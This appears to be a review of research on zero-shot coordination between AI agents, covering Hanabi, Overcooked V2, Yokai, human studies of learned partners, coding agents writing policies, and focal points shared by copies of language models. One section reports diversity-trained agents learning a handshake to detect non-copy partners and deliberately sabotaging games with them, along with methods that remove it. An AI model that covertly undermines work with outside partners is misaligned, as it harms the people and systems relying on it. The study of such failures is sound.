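$$J(\mathrm{BR}) + c\,\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i) + J(\pi_i)\right].$$

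Here $\pi_1$ to $\pi_n$ are the pool, BR is the common best response that designers keep at the end, and $J$ is the average score. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), weighted by $c$, is zero when all the agents play the same way and grows as their games become easier to tell apart. The sum rewards each pool member for playing well with copies of itself and with BR.

In Hanabi, Lupu and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, all trained with other-play. Single agents averaged 23.65 in cross-play. Training a common best response to a pool gave almost the same score, 23.66, but adding the diversity term raised it to 24.09. More partners evidently did not help if they all played alike. The results do not show how well trajectory diversity would work without other-play.

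### Agents that detect strangers

Agents can play differently without having different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two cooks who take different routes around a kitchen but divide the work in the same way. A measure based on their movements counts them as diverse, although each could replace the other without any loss.

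A more direct approach is to train a new agent to score well with copies of itself and badly with an existing agent. If the two have incompatible conventions, their cross-play score will be low. But the new agent can also lower that score by recognising that its partner is not a copy and ruining the game.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) reports this behaviour in agents that spent a quarter of their training games with an existing agent and lost a point for every point the team scored in those games. The new agents averaged almost 24 points with copies of themselves and nearly zero with the existing agent. About once or twice a game, they played a card that hints had already shown to be unplayable. They did the same with agents they had never trained with, so they had learned to sabotage games with any agent that wasn't a copy.

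Sarkar and colleagues call the signal that makes this possible a handshake. In their cooking example, one player starts by putting a plate in an odd place, and a partner that is a copy of that player picks it up. If the plate stays where it is, the first player treats its partner as a stranger and stops cooperating. The handshake takes a few seconds at most, so it hardly affects self-play. It is itself a private convention, although it identifies a partner and carries no information about the task.

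If the pool were full of such agents, the final agent would mostly learn to deal with partners that refuse to cooperate. The pool was meant to expose it to several sensible ways of playing.

### How ADVERSITY hides the partner's identity

ADVERSITY, Cui and colleagues' fix, builds on off-belief learning. The real game continues as usual, but at every turn the software randomly chooses between two setups for the imagined copy used for training. Usually, the new agent plays with itself in that copy, and points count as normal. With a set probability, the existing agent instead takes over for one turn, the software draws the hidden cards as if that agent's conventions had produced the whole game so far, and the rewards change sign.

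The agent has to choose its move without knowing whether its partner is a copy of itself or the existing agent. It can't tell from earlier moves, because the same visible history can lead to either case. An obviously bad move would lower the score whenever the partner is a copy. The agent can do well in both cases only by making moves that a copy understands and the existing agent misreads.

Cui and colleagues train seven levels in this way. The probability of a switch starts at 25% and falls to zero, so the last levels use ordinary off-belief learning. The table compares ADVERSITY with the simpler training, using averages over three runs of each. Sabotage means playing a card that hints have already ruled out, in games with the existing agent.

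| Existing agent | Sabotages per game, simple training | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY | Cross-play between runs, simple training | Cross-play between runs, ADVERSITY |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rank-hinting bot | 2.36 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 24.09 |
| Colour-hinting bot | 1.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 10.93 |
| Bot trained on human games | 2.17 | 0.05 | 6.22 | 21.38 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 2.04 | 0.09 | 3.39 | 8.33 |

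ADVERSITY reduced sabotage to about the rate of ordinary mistakes and risky bets. Its agents did badly only with partners whose conventions differed from theirs. One agent, trained to differ from the rank-hinting bot, scored 2.2 with that bot but 19.8 with the colour-hinting bot. The matching agent from the simpler training scored almost nothing with either bot.

Compatibility between runs was much less consistent. Runs agreed closely when they had to differ from the rank-hinting bot, but not when they had to differ from the colour-hinting bot or the off-belief agent. There may be several good ways to be incompatible with those two, in which case each run would choose one arbitrarily. The method also takes a lot of compute, which makes it hard to build a large pool.

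### How CoMeDi handles games with no hidden information

ADVERSITY's repair depends on hidden cards that the software can redraw. In a game where both players see everything, it has nothing to reinterpret. Sarkar and colleagues designed CoMeDi for such games. It trains agents one after another, and each new agent $\pi_n$ maximises

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - a\,J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + b\,J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier agent that works best with it, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The last term, mixed-play, removes the handshake. Up to a random moment, the software draws moves from a mixture of self-play and cross-play. From then on, the agent plays with a copy of itself and earns normal rewards, without being told of the change.

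In the kitchen example, the plate may stay where it is during mixed-play even though the agent's next partner is a copy of itself. The missing handshake is therefore no longer a reliable sign that the rewards have changed, and an agent that responds to it by refusing to cook loses points.

Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed-play in a small game where two players move along a line of five positions and try to land on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16% of cross-play games, and the new agent averaged 1.62 of a possible 2 points in self-play. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, the new agent never stepped off and earned the full 2 points. Too much mixed-play can remove the diversity it was meant to protect. At a weight of 1, the new agent copied the earlier agent exactly in 24% of games.

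Mixed-play also helped agents cooperate with people. Sarkar and colleagues trained a final agent on each pool and tested the agents with 25 participants in a cooking game. CoMeDi's agent averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the version without mixed-play and 2.08 for self-play.

Neither repair stops an agent from accepting a slightly worse score with its copies just to do worse with others. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show why with a one-move game. Suppose one player chooses a row and the other a column, with these payoffs:

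| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

A made-up example reproduces the problem. Two sensible pairs, one playing A with C and the other B with F, would earn 10 points in self-play and 8 in cross-play, when they swap partners. If they play A with D and B with E instead, self-play falls to 9 and cross-play falls to 0. A method that rewards low cross-play prefers the second arrangement, although it only makes the pairs harder to work with. Hiding the partner's identity doesn't help, because players see nothing before their only move. Lauffer and colleagues' method allows cross-play to fall only when the change benefits self-play.

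### Partners with blocked routes and partners with known types

Another way to create different partners is to penalise them for entering chosen situations, such as particular squares on a grid, as in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). A partner that must avoid the nearest route finds another way to do the task. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, but it is not penalised and doesn't know which situations its partners are penalised for entering. The software gradually removes the penalties for situations that are essential to the task, because the main agent learns little from partners that cannot finish it.

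The researchers tested state blocking on a five-by-five grid where four agents start in the middle and must each reach a different goal. The goals can be assigned in 24 ways, so the agents need a convention for choosing one. Over ten runs, state blocking averaged 957 points in cross-play and 982 in self-play. Ordinary IPPO scored 990 in self-play but only 77 in cross-play, where fictitious co-play, the best of the other methods, scored 236. The gap is too large for chance to explain. However, the result comes from one small task in which agents can see where their partners are heading, and the researchers tuned state blocking for each environment.

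A single agent may struggle to learn from a very large pool of partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a 16-round game in which Alice signals a number from 1 to 4 with one of four actions. Bob guesses the number and then learns the answer, which gives him a chance to work out her code. As the pool of Alices grew, a single Bob trained with all of them settled on a fixed compromise. Ni and colleagues got better results by grouping partners that played well together, training a specialist for each group, and choosing a specialist during the game based on the partner's behaviour. This method leaves the Alices' private codes in place and trains Bob to recognise them.

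### What each method assumes and removes

| Method | What it assumes | Which conventions it removes |
|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | Good actions still look good when partners often act at random | Signalling and choice conventions that differ between runs, if entropy is above the threshold |
| Random changes to the partner's moves | Designers can alter the partner's moves in training | None completely; it reduces reliance on exact signals |
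| Synchronous k-level training | Designers share a random starting policy and a number of levels | Signals fitted to one frozen partner |
| Fictitious co-play | The pool resembles future partners | Habits that work with only one training partner |
| Trajectory diversity | Different-looking play reflects different strategies | Habits that fail with some of a varied pool |
| ADVERSITY | Turn-taking, visible moves, hidden information and a simulator that can redraw it | Handshakes, and arbitrary signals that off-belief learning blocks |
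| CoMeDi | Training can switch partners during a game | Handshakes, including those in fully visible games |
| State blocking | Partners can complete the task in several ways | Fixed choices about who does what |

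## Do agents that agree across training runs also cooperate with strangers?

Agents that agree across training runs often fail to cooperate with strangers, who may not know the conventions that every run learned. In Hanabi, agents trained with the method that has the best cross-play score do much worse with human-like bots than agents trained with off-belief learning. Agents from both methods fail with a bot that follows a written human convention system.

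### High cross-play, low scores with outside partners

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested published Hanabi agents with three outside partners. Two were bots trained on games between people, and the third was the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-built program that they set to follow Level 1 of the H-Group's conventions. Teams that lost all three lives scored zero.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-trained bots | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
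|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy IPPO | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 (built on IPPO) | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The outside partners are competent players. With copies of themselves, the human-trained bots average 23.80 and the Will-Hanabi bot 21.05.

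High-entropy agents scored almost 13 points less with the human-trained bots than with one another, while level-4 off-belief agents lost only about 4. Ordinary IPPO, whose agents often misread partners from other runs, scored 2 points higher with these bots than high-entropy IPPO did, though that lead could be chance because ordinary IPPO's average has a standard error of 1.54. High-entropy training raised cross-play scores by almost 9 points, but none of that gain showed up with the human-trained bots.

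High-entropy agents may share a convention specific to their training method. High entropy makes every run settle on the same way of playing, but nothing in the training favours the way people play. The four runs scored almost the same with the human-trained bots (standard error 0.09), as we would expect if the agents all played alike.

Off-belief agents also share conventions across runs, but some of their conventions resemble human ones. At higher levels, the agents treat a colour hint as a sign that a card is playable, as experienced people do. That overlap may explain much of the 19.70 score. The level-6 agents did better in cross-play than the level-4 agents but scored almost 5 points less with the human-trained bots. The extra levels may have made their play less like human play, but the two sets of agents also used different learning algorithms, so the cause is unclear from this comparison.

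### How to build a human-like bot

How well these scores predict cooperation with people depends on the bots. The bots come from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues created because tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, all between people who used H-Group conventions, and built two bots for each number of players.

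The first of two training stages was behavioural cloning, in which a network with memory learned to predict each person's next move from everything that person had seen. Such clones are brittle, because one odd move can lead to a position that the human games do not cover. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, and the three-player clones did so in 76% and 66%.

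In the second stage, the clone continued to learn by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. Training minimised

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}$ is the usual IPPO loss and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the new policy $\pi$ gives every move the same probability as the clone, and grows as the two differ. The finished two-player bots averaged 22.55 and 22.97 in self-play, and they scored zero in no more than one game in a thousand.

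Dizdarević and colleagues then checked whether the bots still played like people. In games held out from training, the two-player bots' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, a little less often than the clones' did. The person's move was among the bot's four most likely choices 95% of the time. When a hint token was available, the bots gave a hint on 45% and 48% of turns, and people did so on 47%. Dizdarević and colleagues made these comparisons using records of human games and had not yet tested the bots in live games with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

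The challenge keeps the bots on a server to stop researchers from tuning agents to them. Entrants register in advance and get one set of 1,000 games. They may train on 3,079 published human games, but the rest of the data is private.

On the first two-player leaderboard, level-4 off-belief learning scored highest, with 21.04 points, without using any human games. An agent built as the best partner for a clone trained on the published games scored 19.41. Fictitious co-play averaged 14.01, other-play 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained the clone on all the private games instead, its partner scored 22.59, so plentiful data from the right community nearly closes the gap to the bots' own average of 22.76.

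### What else could explain the low scores?

A game scores zero if the players lose their third life, and a few misread hints can cost all three, so an agent that shares most of a partner's conventions may still have a low average. Other-play's average on the leaderboard was 13.91 but its median was 19, so most games went reasonably well and the rest went very badly. If the games that did not score zero averaged 20 points, about three games in ten must have scored zero.

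The partners also resemble only one kind of human player. Everyone in the training data used H-Group conventions, which a casual player would not know, and the Will-Hanabi bot follows its version of them by rule. All four methods in the comparison scored between about 4 and 6 with that bot. Those scores mostly reflect a mismatch with one written system and are not evidence of which method would suit a person who has never read it.

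A third possibility is that the human-trained bots play badly in positions that rarely arise between people. Their memory lets them consider a partner's earlier moves, but they had little practice with partners who use other conventions. This weakness could lower every agent's score, but it cannot alone explain the 8-point difference between high-entropy and level-4 off-belief agents, because both played with the same bots.

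### What people think of learned partners

The small test of other-play in 2020 recorded only scores. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues also asked people what they thought of their partners. Each of 29 adults played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written bot that uses common human conventions. The participants did not know which was which, and the researchers varied the order.

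Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and understanding. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that participants found the learned partner unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well. Scores rose in the second set of games, probably because people were learning. Many participants rated themselves as experienced players, who may have had firmer expectations about what a hint should mean. Those who rated themselves as more experienced tended to score higher only in games with SmartBot.

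In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight bots. After four games with each bot, they rated it on qualities such as trust, predictability and teamwork. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based bots, so people do not dislike learned partners in general. Other-play again rated poorly, but SmartBot's ratings were about the same, so the study did not reproduce the clear preference for SmartBot over other-play found in 2021.

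The researchers also asked which measurements, made without people, would have predicted the ratings. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Leaving out a bot that moved at random, they found:

| Measurement | Correlation with people's teamwork rating |
|---|---:|
| Self-play score | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score within the same method | 0.23 |
| Score with a mixed pool of other bots | 0.05 |
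| Score with the person | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ratings. Cross-play within a method also applied to just five of the bots, too few to support a general rule. Scores with the mixed pool predicted ratings no better, so testing an agent with many other bots is evidently no substitute for testing it with people. Other-play averaged the highest score with that pool, 16.40, and level-4 off-belief learning averaged only 13.54, yet people rated the off-belief agent much more highly.

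Visible blunders may matter more than you would expect from the averages. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. Bots rarely play cards that hints have already shown to be unplayable, but those plays accounted for 43% of the presses that followed a bot's play of a card.

### Overcooked V2 and signals without a fixed meaning

Hanabi has also become too easy as a test of cross-play, since high-entropy agents score almost as well with partners from other training runs as with their own. The original version of the cooking game Overcooked did little to test whether agents could settle on compatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that agents from separate runs failed in that version mainly because their partners led them into situations they had never seen in training. Agents that had practised in more situations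 did much better.

Overcooked V2 gives the cooks different information and changes the requested recipe at random. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Its six kitchens pose three kinds of problem, with two kitchens for each:

- In grounded coordination, one cook can see the recipe and can press a button that shows it to the other, at a cost of 5 points. The message needs no prior agreement.
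- In demonstration cooking, the informed cook can show what is wanted by putting the first ingredient in a shared pot.
- In test-time coordination, the informed cook can only use arbitrary signals, such as where to stand or put an object. The cooks have to work out a code during the game, using the results of their deliveries.

Neither off-belief learning nor high-entropy training aims at the third kind. A cook that avoids arbitrary signals cannot pass on the recipe, and one with a fixed code may meet a partner with the opposite code. The cooks need a procedure for agreeing on a code with any partner they meet.

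Earlier methods mostly failed. In the smaller test-time kitchen, ordinary self-play averaged 145 points with its training partner but −81 in cross-play, because separately trained cooks kept delivering the wrong dish. In cross-play, self-play with broader coverage of the game's states scored −55, other-play scored −3, and fictitious co-play scored 6. Fictitious co-play also scored only 35 with its own training partner.

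### Yokai and the decision to stop

The card game Yokai tests other skills. In the version that most agents play, two players sort nine face-down cards into three colour groups. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) implements the game in software and tests the leading methods on it.

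Suppose Alice is playing Yokai and knows that one card is blue. She sees Bob look at that card and another, then move them together. She can infer that the second card is blue too, without having seen it. Hanabi also rewards such inferences, but its cards stay in a player's hand and its hints are always true. In Yokai, the cards move around, a hint may show several colours, and a player may even put a hint on a card whose colour it doesn't show.

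Players must also decide when to stop. The score for a won game is

$$S = 5N_{\text{face-down}} + 2N_{\text{unplaced}} + N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the four numbers count hint cards that are still face-down, revealed but not placed, placed correctly and placed wrongly. With four hint cards, a pair that uses them all correctly earns 4 points. Stopping earlier can earn far more, but a team that stops before the colours are grouped gets nothing or a small penalty.

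| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High-entropy IPPO | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Other-play does best here, although it trails the other two specialised methods in Hanabi. A large part of the trouble came from decisions to end a game early. When ordinary IPPO agents did so, they won 92% of the time with their training partner and 50% of the time with agents from other runs. Other-play agents won 93% and 83% of the time, respectively.

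Other-play's result also depended on which symmetries the designers included. Shuffling only the colours gave a cross-play score of 2.1, while rotating only the board gave 4.8, the same as doing both. The most damaging conventions therefore probably involved places or directions on the board, and a designer who had worked only with Hanabi might not think to randomise those.

Five people who played 25 games averaged 5.7 points, a result Ruhdorfer and colleagues offer only as a rough illustration. The people had to remember the cards, whereas the software kept showing the agents every card they had seen. Without that help, other-play scored 0.0. Ordinary self-play scored 0.0 in the full 16-card game even with the help, so the full game did not yet test coordination between strangers.

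### Language models that write the policy as code

Gessler and colleagues concluded that agents would need new algorithms that adapt during play. Chirra and colleagues got much better results in both games without designing one. They gave the task to coding agents, language models with standard tools for writing and running programs. Each run went as follows:

1. The model started in a fresh workspace with the rules, an empty policy and a way to run games. It had no internet access, could not read the simulator's source code, and saw nothing from other runs. Every run received a differently worded prompt.
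2. It wrote a program that chose each player's moves from what that player had seen.
3. It ran the program with a copy of itself, looked at the score, and revised the code. It also kept a log of what each change was meant to test.
4. After at most two hours, it kept the version it judged most likely to do well with a partner written independently. The games that counted used only this program, with no further help from the model.

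The models received official feedback only from self-play, but their prompt set the goal of scoring high with unknown partners. It also described self-play as "a useful competence diagnostic" and warned against private conventions. A neural network in ordinary self-play gets no such instruction. Some models also wrote programs that imitated strangers, to practise with. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, tested one of its programs with cooks that used different signals, then revised it to switch codes when a partner seemed confused. It next tested the program with half-speed cooks to check that slow partners did not trigger needless switches.

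Each model produced six programs per task. For each Overcooked V2 kitchen, the next table compares two models' cross-play scores with the best score from six earlier methods.

| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
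| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In nine-card Yokai, programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for other-play. When players had to remember the cards, Astra's programs averaged 6.5 and Fable's averaged 6.9, both above the small human sample. Each model's programs reached 8.0 in the 16-card game. Across the original Overcooked V2 kitchens and the Yokai settings, pairs of programs written by different models beat the best earlier cross-play scores, and Astra's programs scored highest when paired with Fable's.

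Weaker models did not manage this. In nine-card Yokai, GPT-5.5's programs averaged 2.0 in cross-play, and those of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, averaged 0.7. Chirra and colleagues also tested how much revision helped three models, and the final program scored higher in cross-play than the first attempt in all 30 combinations of model and task. But much of the improvement over earlier methods came from the model, since Astra still beat the strongest of them in nine of ten tasks when it had to write a program in one go, with no tools or feedback.

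### How the programs reach agreement during a game

The researchers could see how the programs coordinate by reading their code. In one of Astra's programs for the smaller test-time kitchen, the informed cook puts down a marker and watches which ingredient its partner adds to the pot. It records the response and reuses markers that produced the right dish. If nothing happens for a while, it tries another marker. If the partner starts responding differently, it discards what it has learned.

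The other cook also adapts. It learns how long its partner takes to update a marker after a delivery. If the marker changes while food is already in the pot, the cook treats the change as a correction, revises its interpretation of the marker, and can set the unwanted dish aside.

These programs do start with a preferred code, which may be arbitrary, but unlike a self-play policy, they treat it as a first guess. Similarly, a Hanabi program by Fable favors cards that a hint seems to recommend, but favors them less after one such card fails. After a second failure, it stops favoring them and relies on the hints' literal content.

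### Written conventions and a hybrid

Hanabi was harder for the coding agents. Their programs scored at most about 19.5 in cross-play, 5 points below high-entropy IPPO. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that tracks what a long history of moves implies about hidden cards.

They then gave the models the H-Group's Level 1 conventions as text. This addresses a situation that zero-shot coordination leaves out, in which partners have never trained together but have read the same guide. They also built a hybrid, in which a neural network learns by high-entropy self-play while imitating one of the programs. Training minimises

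$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_{\text{code}} \mid \tau^i)\right],$$

where $a_{\text{code}}$ is the move the program would make after the history $\tau^i$, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If the network gives that move a probability of 90%, the term after $\lambda$ adds a penalty of about 0.1 before weighting. At 10%, the penalty is about 2.3. The network can still depart from the program wherever self-play offers enough reward for doing so.

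| Policy | Written conventions | Cross-play | With human-trained bots | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with Astra's programs | Yes | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid with Fable's programs | Yes | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

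The convention guide raised scores with the Will-Hanabi bot by 5 to 8 points but made little difference with the human-trained bots, possibly because people on hanab.live mix in techniques from beyond the first level. The weakest models did worse with the guide. GPT-5.6 Luna's cross-play average fell from 13.19 to 0.93, so a guide helps only a model that can turn it into working code.

The programs also learned the finesse, the indirect hint that off-belief agents barely learned to use. In three-player games, Astra's programs completed 32% of the available simple finesses when they had the text and none without it. The Will-Hanabi bot completed 48%.

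The hybrid's scores also help explain why high-entropy agents fail. The hybrid and the high-entropy agents use the same learning algorithm and do almost equally well in cross-play, but the hybrid scores about 10 points more with the human-trained bots and more than 17 points more with the Will-Hanabi bot. The bots can therefore play well with a strong learned partner, and high-entropy training can produce one. The main change in the hybrid was a push towards particular conventions, so the high-entropy agents probably score lower mostly because of the conventions they learn.

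The outside partners in these tests were programs. Chirra and colleagues caution that the results are not evidence that the agents would coordinate effectively with people in real settings.

### Did the models already know the games?

Language models' training text may include papers about these benchmarks. If two models had learned the same solution from those papers, their programs could agree without being able to cooperate with strangers. Chirra and colleagues therefore questioned four models about the games and had another model grade the answers.

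Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results in Overcooked V2. Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe the problems they pose, yet its programs beat every earlier method there. Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but no model could draw a single layout exactly. In two new kitchens designed for the study, Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary IPPO. IPPO's self-play score was higher than that of Astra's programs in the first new kitchen and about the same in the second.

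The case is weaker for Hanabi. The models earned 83% to 89% of the marks for recalling H-Group conventions, and 42% to 75% for applying them to example positions. A model writing a program without the guide may still draw on it from memory, which could be why Fable's program scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot while off-belief agents scored near 5.

These checks also don't rule out a more general kind of shared knowledge. Two models may both use the left counter for the first recipe because people tend to list things from left to right. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared training may help in this way, and point out that people working with strangers also rely on a shared sense of what actions mean.

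### Stronger models are also better at private conventions

Chirra and colleagues ran a further test on the six original Overcooked V2 kitchens, with the same tools and time limit but a different goal. They told the models to maximise only the self-play score, and kept whichever program scored highest with a copy of itself.

More capable models then wrote programs with higher self-play scores and a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. When the goal was to work with unknown partners, their programs got higher cross-play scores. Greater ability thus made the models better at whichever task they were given, including writing specialised codes that programs from other runs could not decode.

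## Do copies of a language model share conventions that other models lack?

Copies of a language model agree with one another more often than they agree with other models, even when they cannot communicate. But most of the evidence concerns preferences that models acquired in general training. There is little direct evidence of codes that language models learned by training with copies of themselves.

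Copies of a language model can agree because they share focal points or because they learned a code by training together, and other models are more likely to share the focal points. Game theorists call an option a focal point if it stands out enough for people or models to choose it without agreeing to beforehand. For example, most language models say "blue" when asked to name a colour, and so do many people. Copies have the same focal points because they have the same weights, but another model that learned from similar text may share many of them. A code learned by training with copies, like the colour hints of self-play Hanabi agents, may not resemble anything an outsider would think of.

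Experiments with released models cannot always separate the two, because companies do not publish everything about how they train their models. Hayler and colleagues point out that a company may train a model to work well with other instances of itself, for example when one instance delegates tasks to others.

### Naming the same city without talking

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of models with people. In November 2025, they asked 16 language models and 301 people in the United States to name one thing from each of 12 categories, such as cities, colours and positive numbers. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all of which now have much stronger successors.

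One group of people only had to give valid answers. A second group could earn a dollar by giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third could earn a dollar by giving a different answer. The models received corresponding instructions that promised an unspecified reward. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two answers matched.

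| Who is paired | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of a language model agreed with each other more than people did, by 44 points when participants had no reason to match and by 41 points when they did. The incentive raised agreement by about the same amount in both groups, so the models' advantage came mainly from the similar answers they gave even without an incentive.

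The comparison probably understates how much models respond to the incentive, because only the two groups with an incentive were told to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the version without an incentive, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% in the 14 models they could still test.

The incentive also changed the models' answers. Asked for any positive number, they mostly gave 7 or 42, but when they had to match, 79% of their answers were 1. People trying to match preferred 2. Half of the people chose New York as the city, while the models most often chose Paris. People most often chose November as the month, probably because they took part in November, while the models favoured January.

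### What the gap between copies and other models measures

Copies might match more often simply because each model's answers vary little. A short calculation shows that this cannot explain the gap between copies and mixed pairs. Let $p_i(r)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $r$. Two copies match with probability $\sum_r p_i(r)^2$, and two different models match with probability $\sum_r p_i(r)p_j(r)$. The average for the two pairs of copies exceeds the rate for the mixed pair by

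$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_r p_i(r)^2 + \sum_r p_j(r)^2\right] - \sum_r p_i(r)p_j(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r \left[p_i(r)-p_j(r)\right]^2.$$

On average, copies of the same model match each other more often than a mixed pair does, unless the two models give each answer at the same rate. Suppose one model says "blue" nine times in ten and "red" otherwise, while another does the reverse. Copies of either model match 82% of the time, but a mixed pair matches 18% of the time.

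The 20-point gap in the matching task therefore reflects habits that copies of a model share and other models lack. Still, different models matched 52% of the time, well above the rate for people, so much of what copies agree on is common to language models in general.

### Trying to differ from a copy

Shared habits hurt coordination when the players have to choose different answers. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, two copies that receive the same prompt can never differ. They need either randomness in their answers or different prompts.

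The models mostly reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but copies often picked the same obscure thing. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, matched its copies 93% of the time when rewarded for differing. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced matches under all three instructions.

Ballestero and colleagues also had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Agreement between copies fell to 12%, compared with 26% for the same models under the ordinary instruction to differ. The models therefore knew enough answers to vary their choices more than they did under the ordinary instruction.

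Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on agreement, raising it by 1.7 percentage points when the task rewarded matching and lowering it by 2.0 points when the task rewarded differing. The models' written reasoning changed more than their answers. They referred to the copy and looked more often for a uniquely obvious choice. In this task, copies seem to match because they respond alike, whether or not they know who their partner is.

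### More reasoning did not make focal points clearer

Models do worse when an option stands out for cultural reasons. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They focused on seven models with published weights: three Llama models, two Qwen models, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B.

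The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players pick the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1 however long the list is, and players who match half the time on four options score 2. The models scored higher than people when told only to pick an option. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to pick central options while people used a wider range of cues.

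GPT-oss-120B coordinated no better at its medium and high reasoning settings than at its low setting, and sometimes did worse. Its records contain long arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option on the list. That rule works as a convention only if both players see the same order, but the researchers had shuffled the lists, so the first option varied from one run to the next.

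Agreement rose substantially when all the players came from one family of models, because their answers varied less. Asking a mixed group of models for the option most culturally relevant to people also raised agreement, to or above the human level on both sets of questions. Asking for the option most salient to people made little difference. A focal point can therefore depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the weights.

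### Opposite codes that both seem natural

The cat-and-dog game requires players to share a code, not just settle on one answer as they do when choosing the same city. Hayler and colleagues gave models a written description of the game and told them to choose moves that would work with unfamiliar partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged that neither light code was inherently better, then chose "on" to mean "cat". GPT-5.2 called the opposite code "the natural convention" and guessed "dog".

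Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently enough to succeed with copies of itself, which makes the code a clear example of a signalling convention that copies share and another model lacks. Other models had no usable code. Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral 14B turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the barrier as Alice and bailed out as Bob if they saw only the light.

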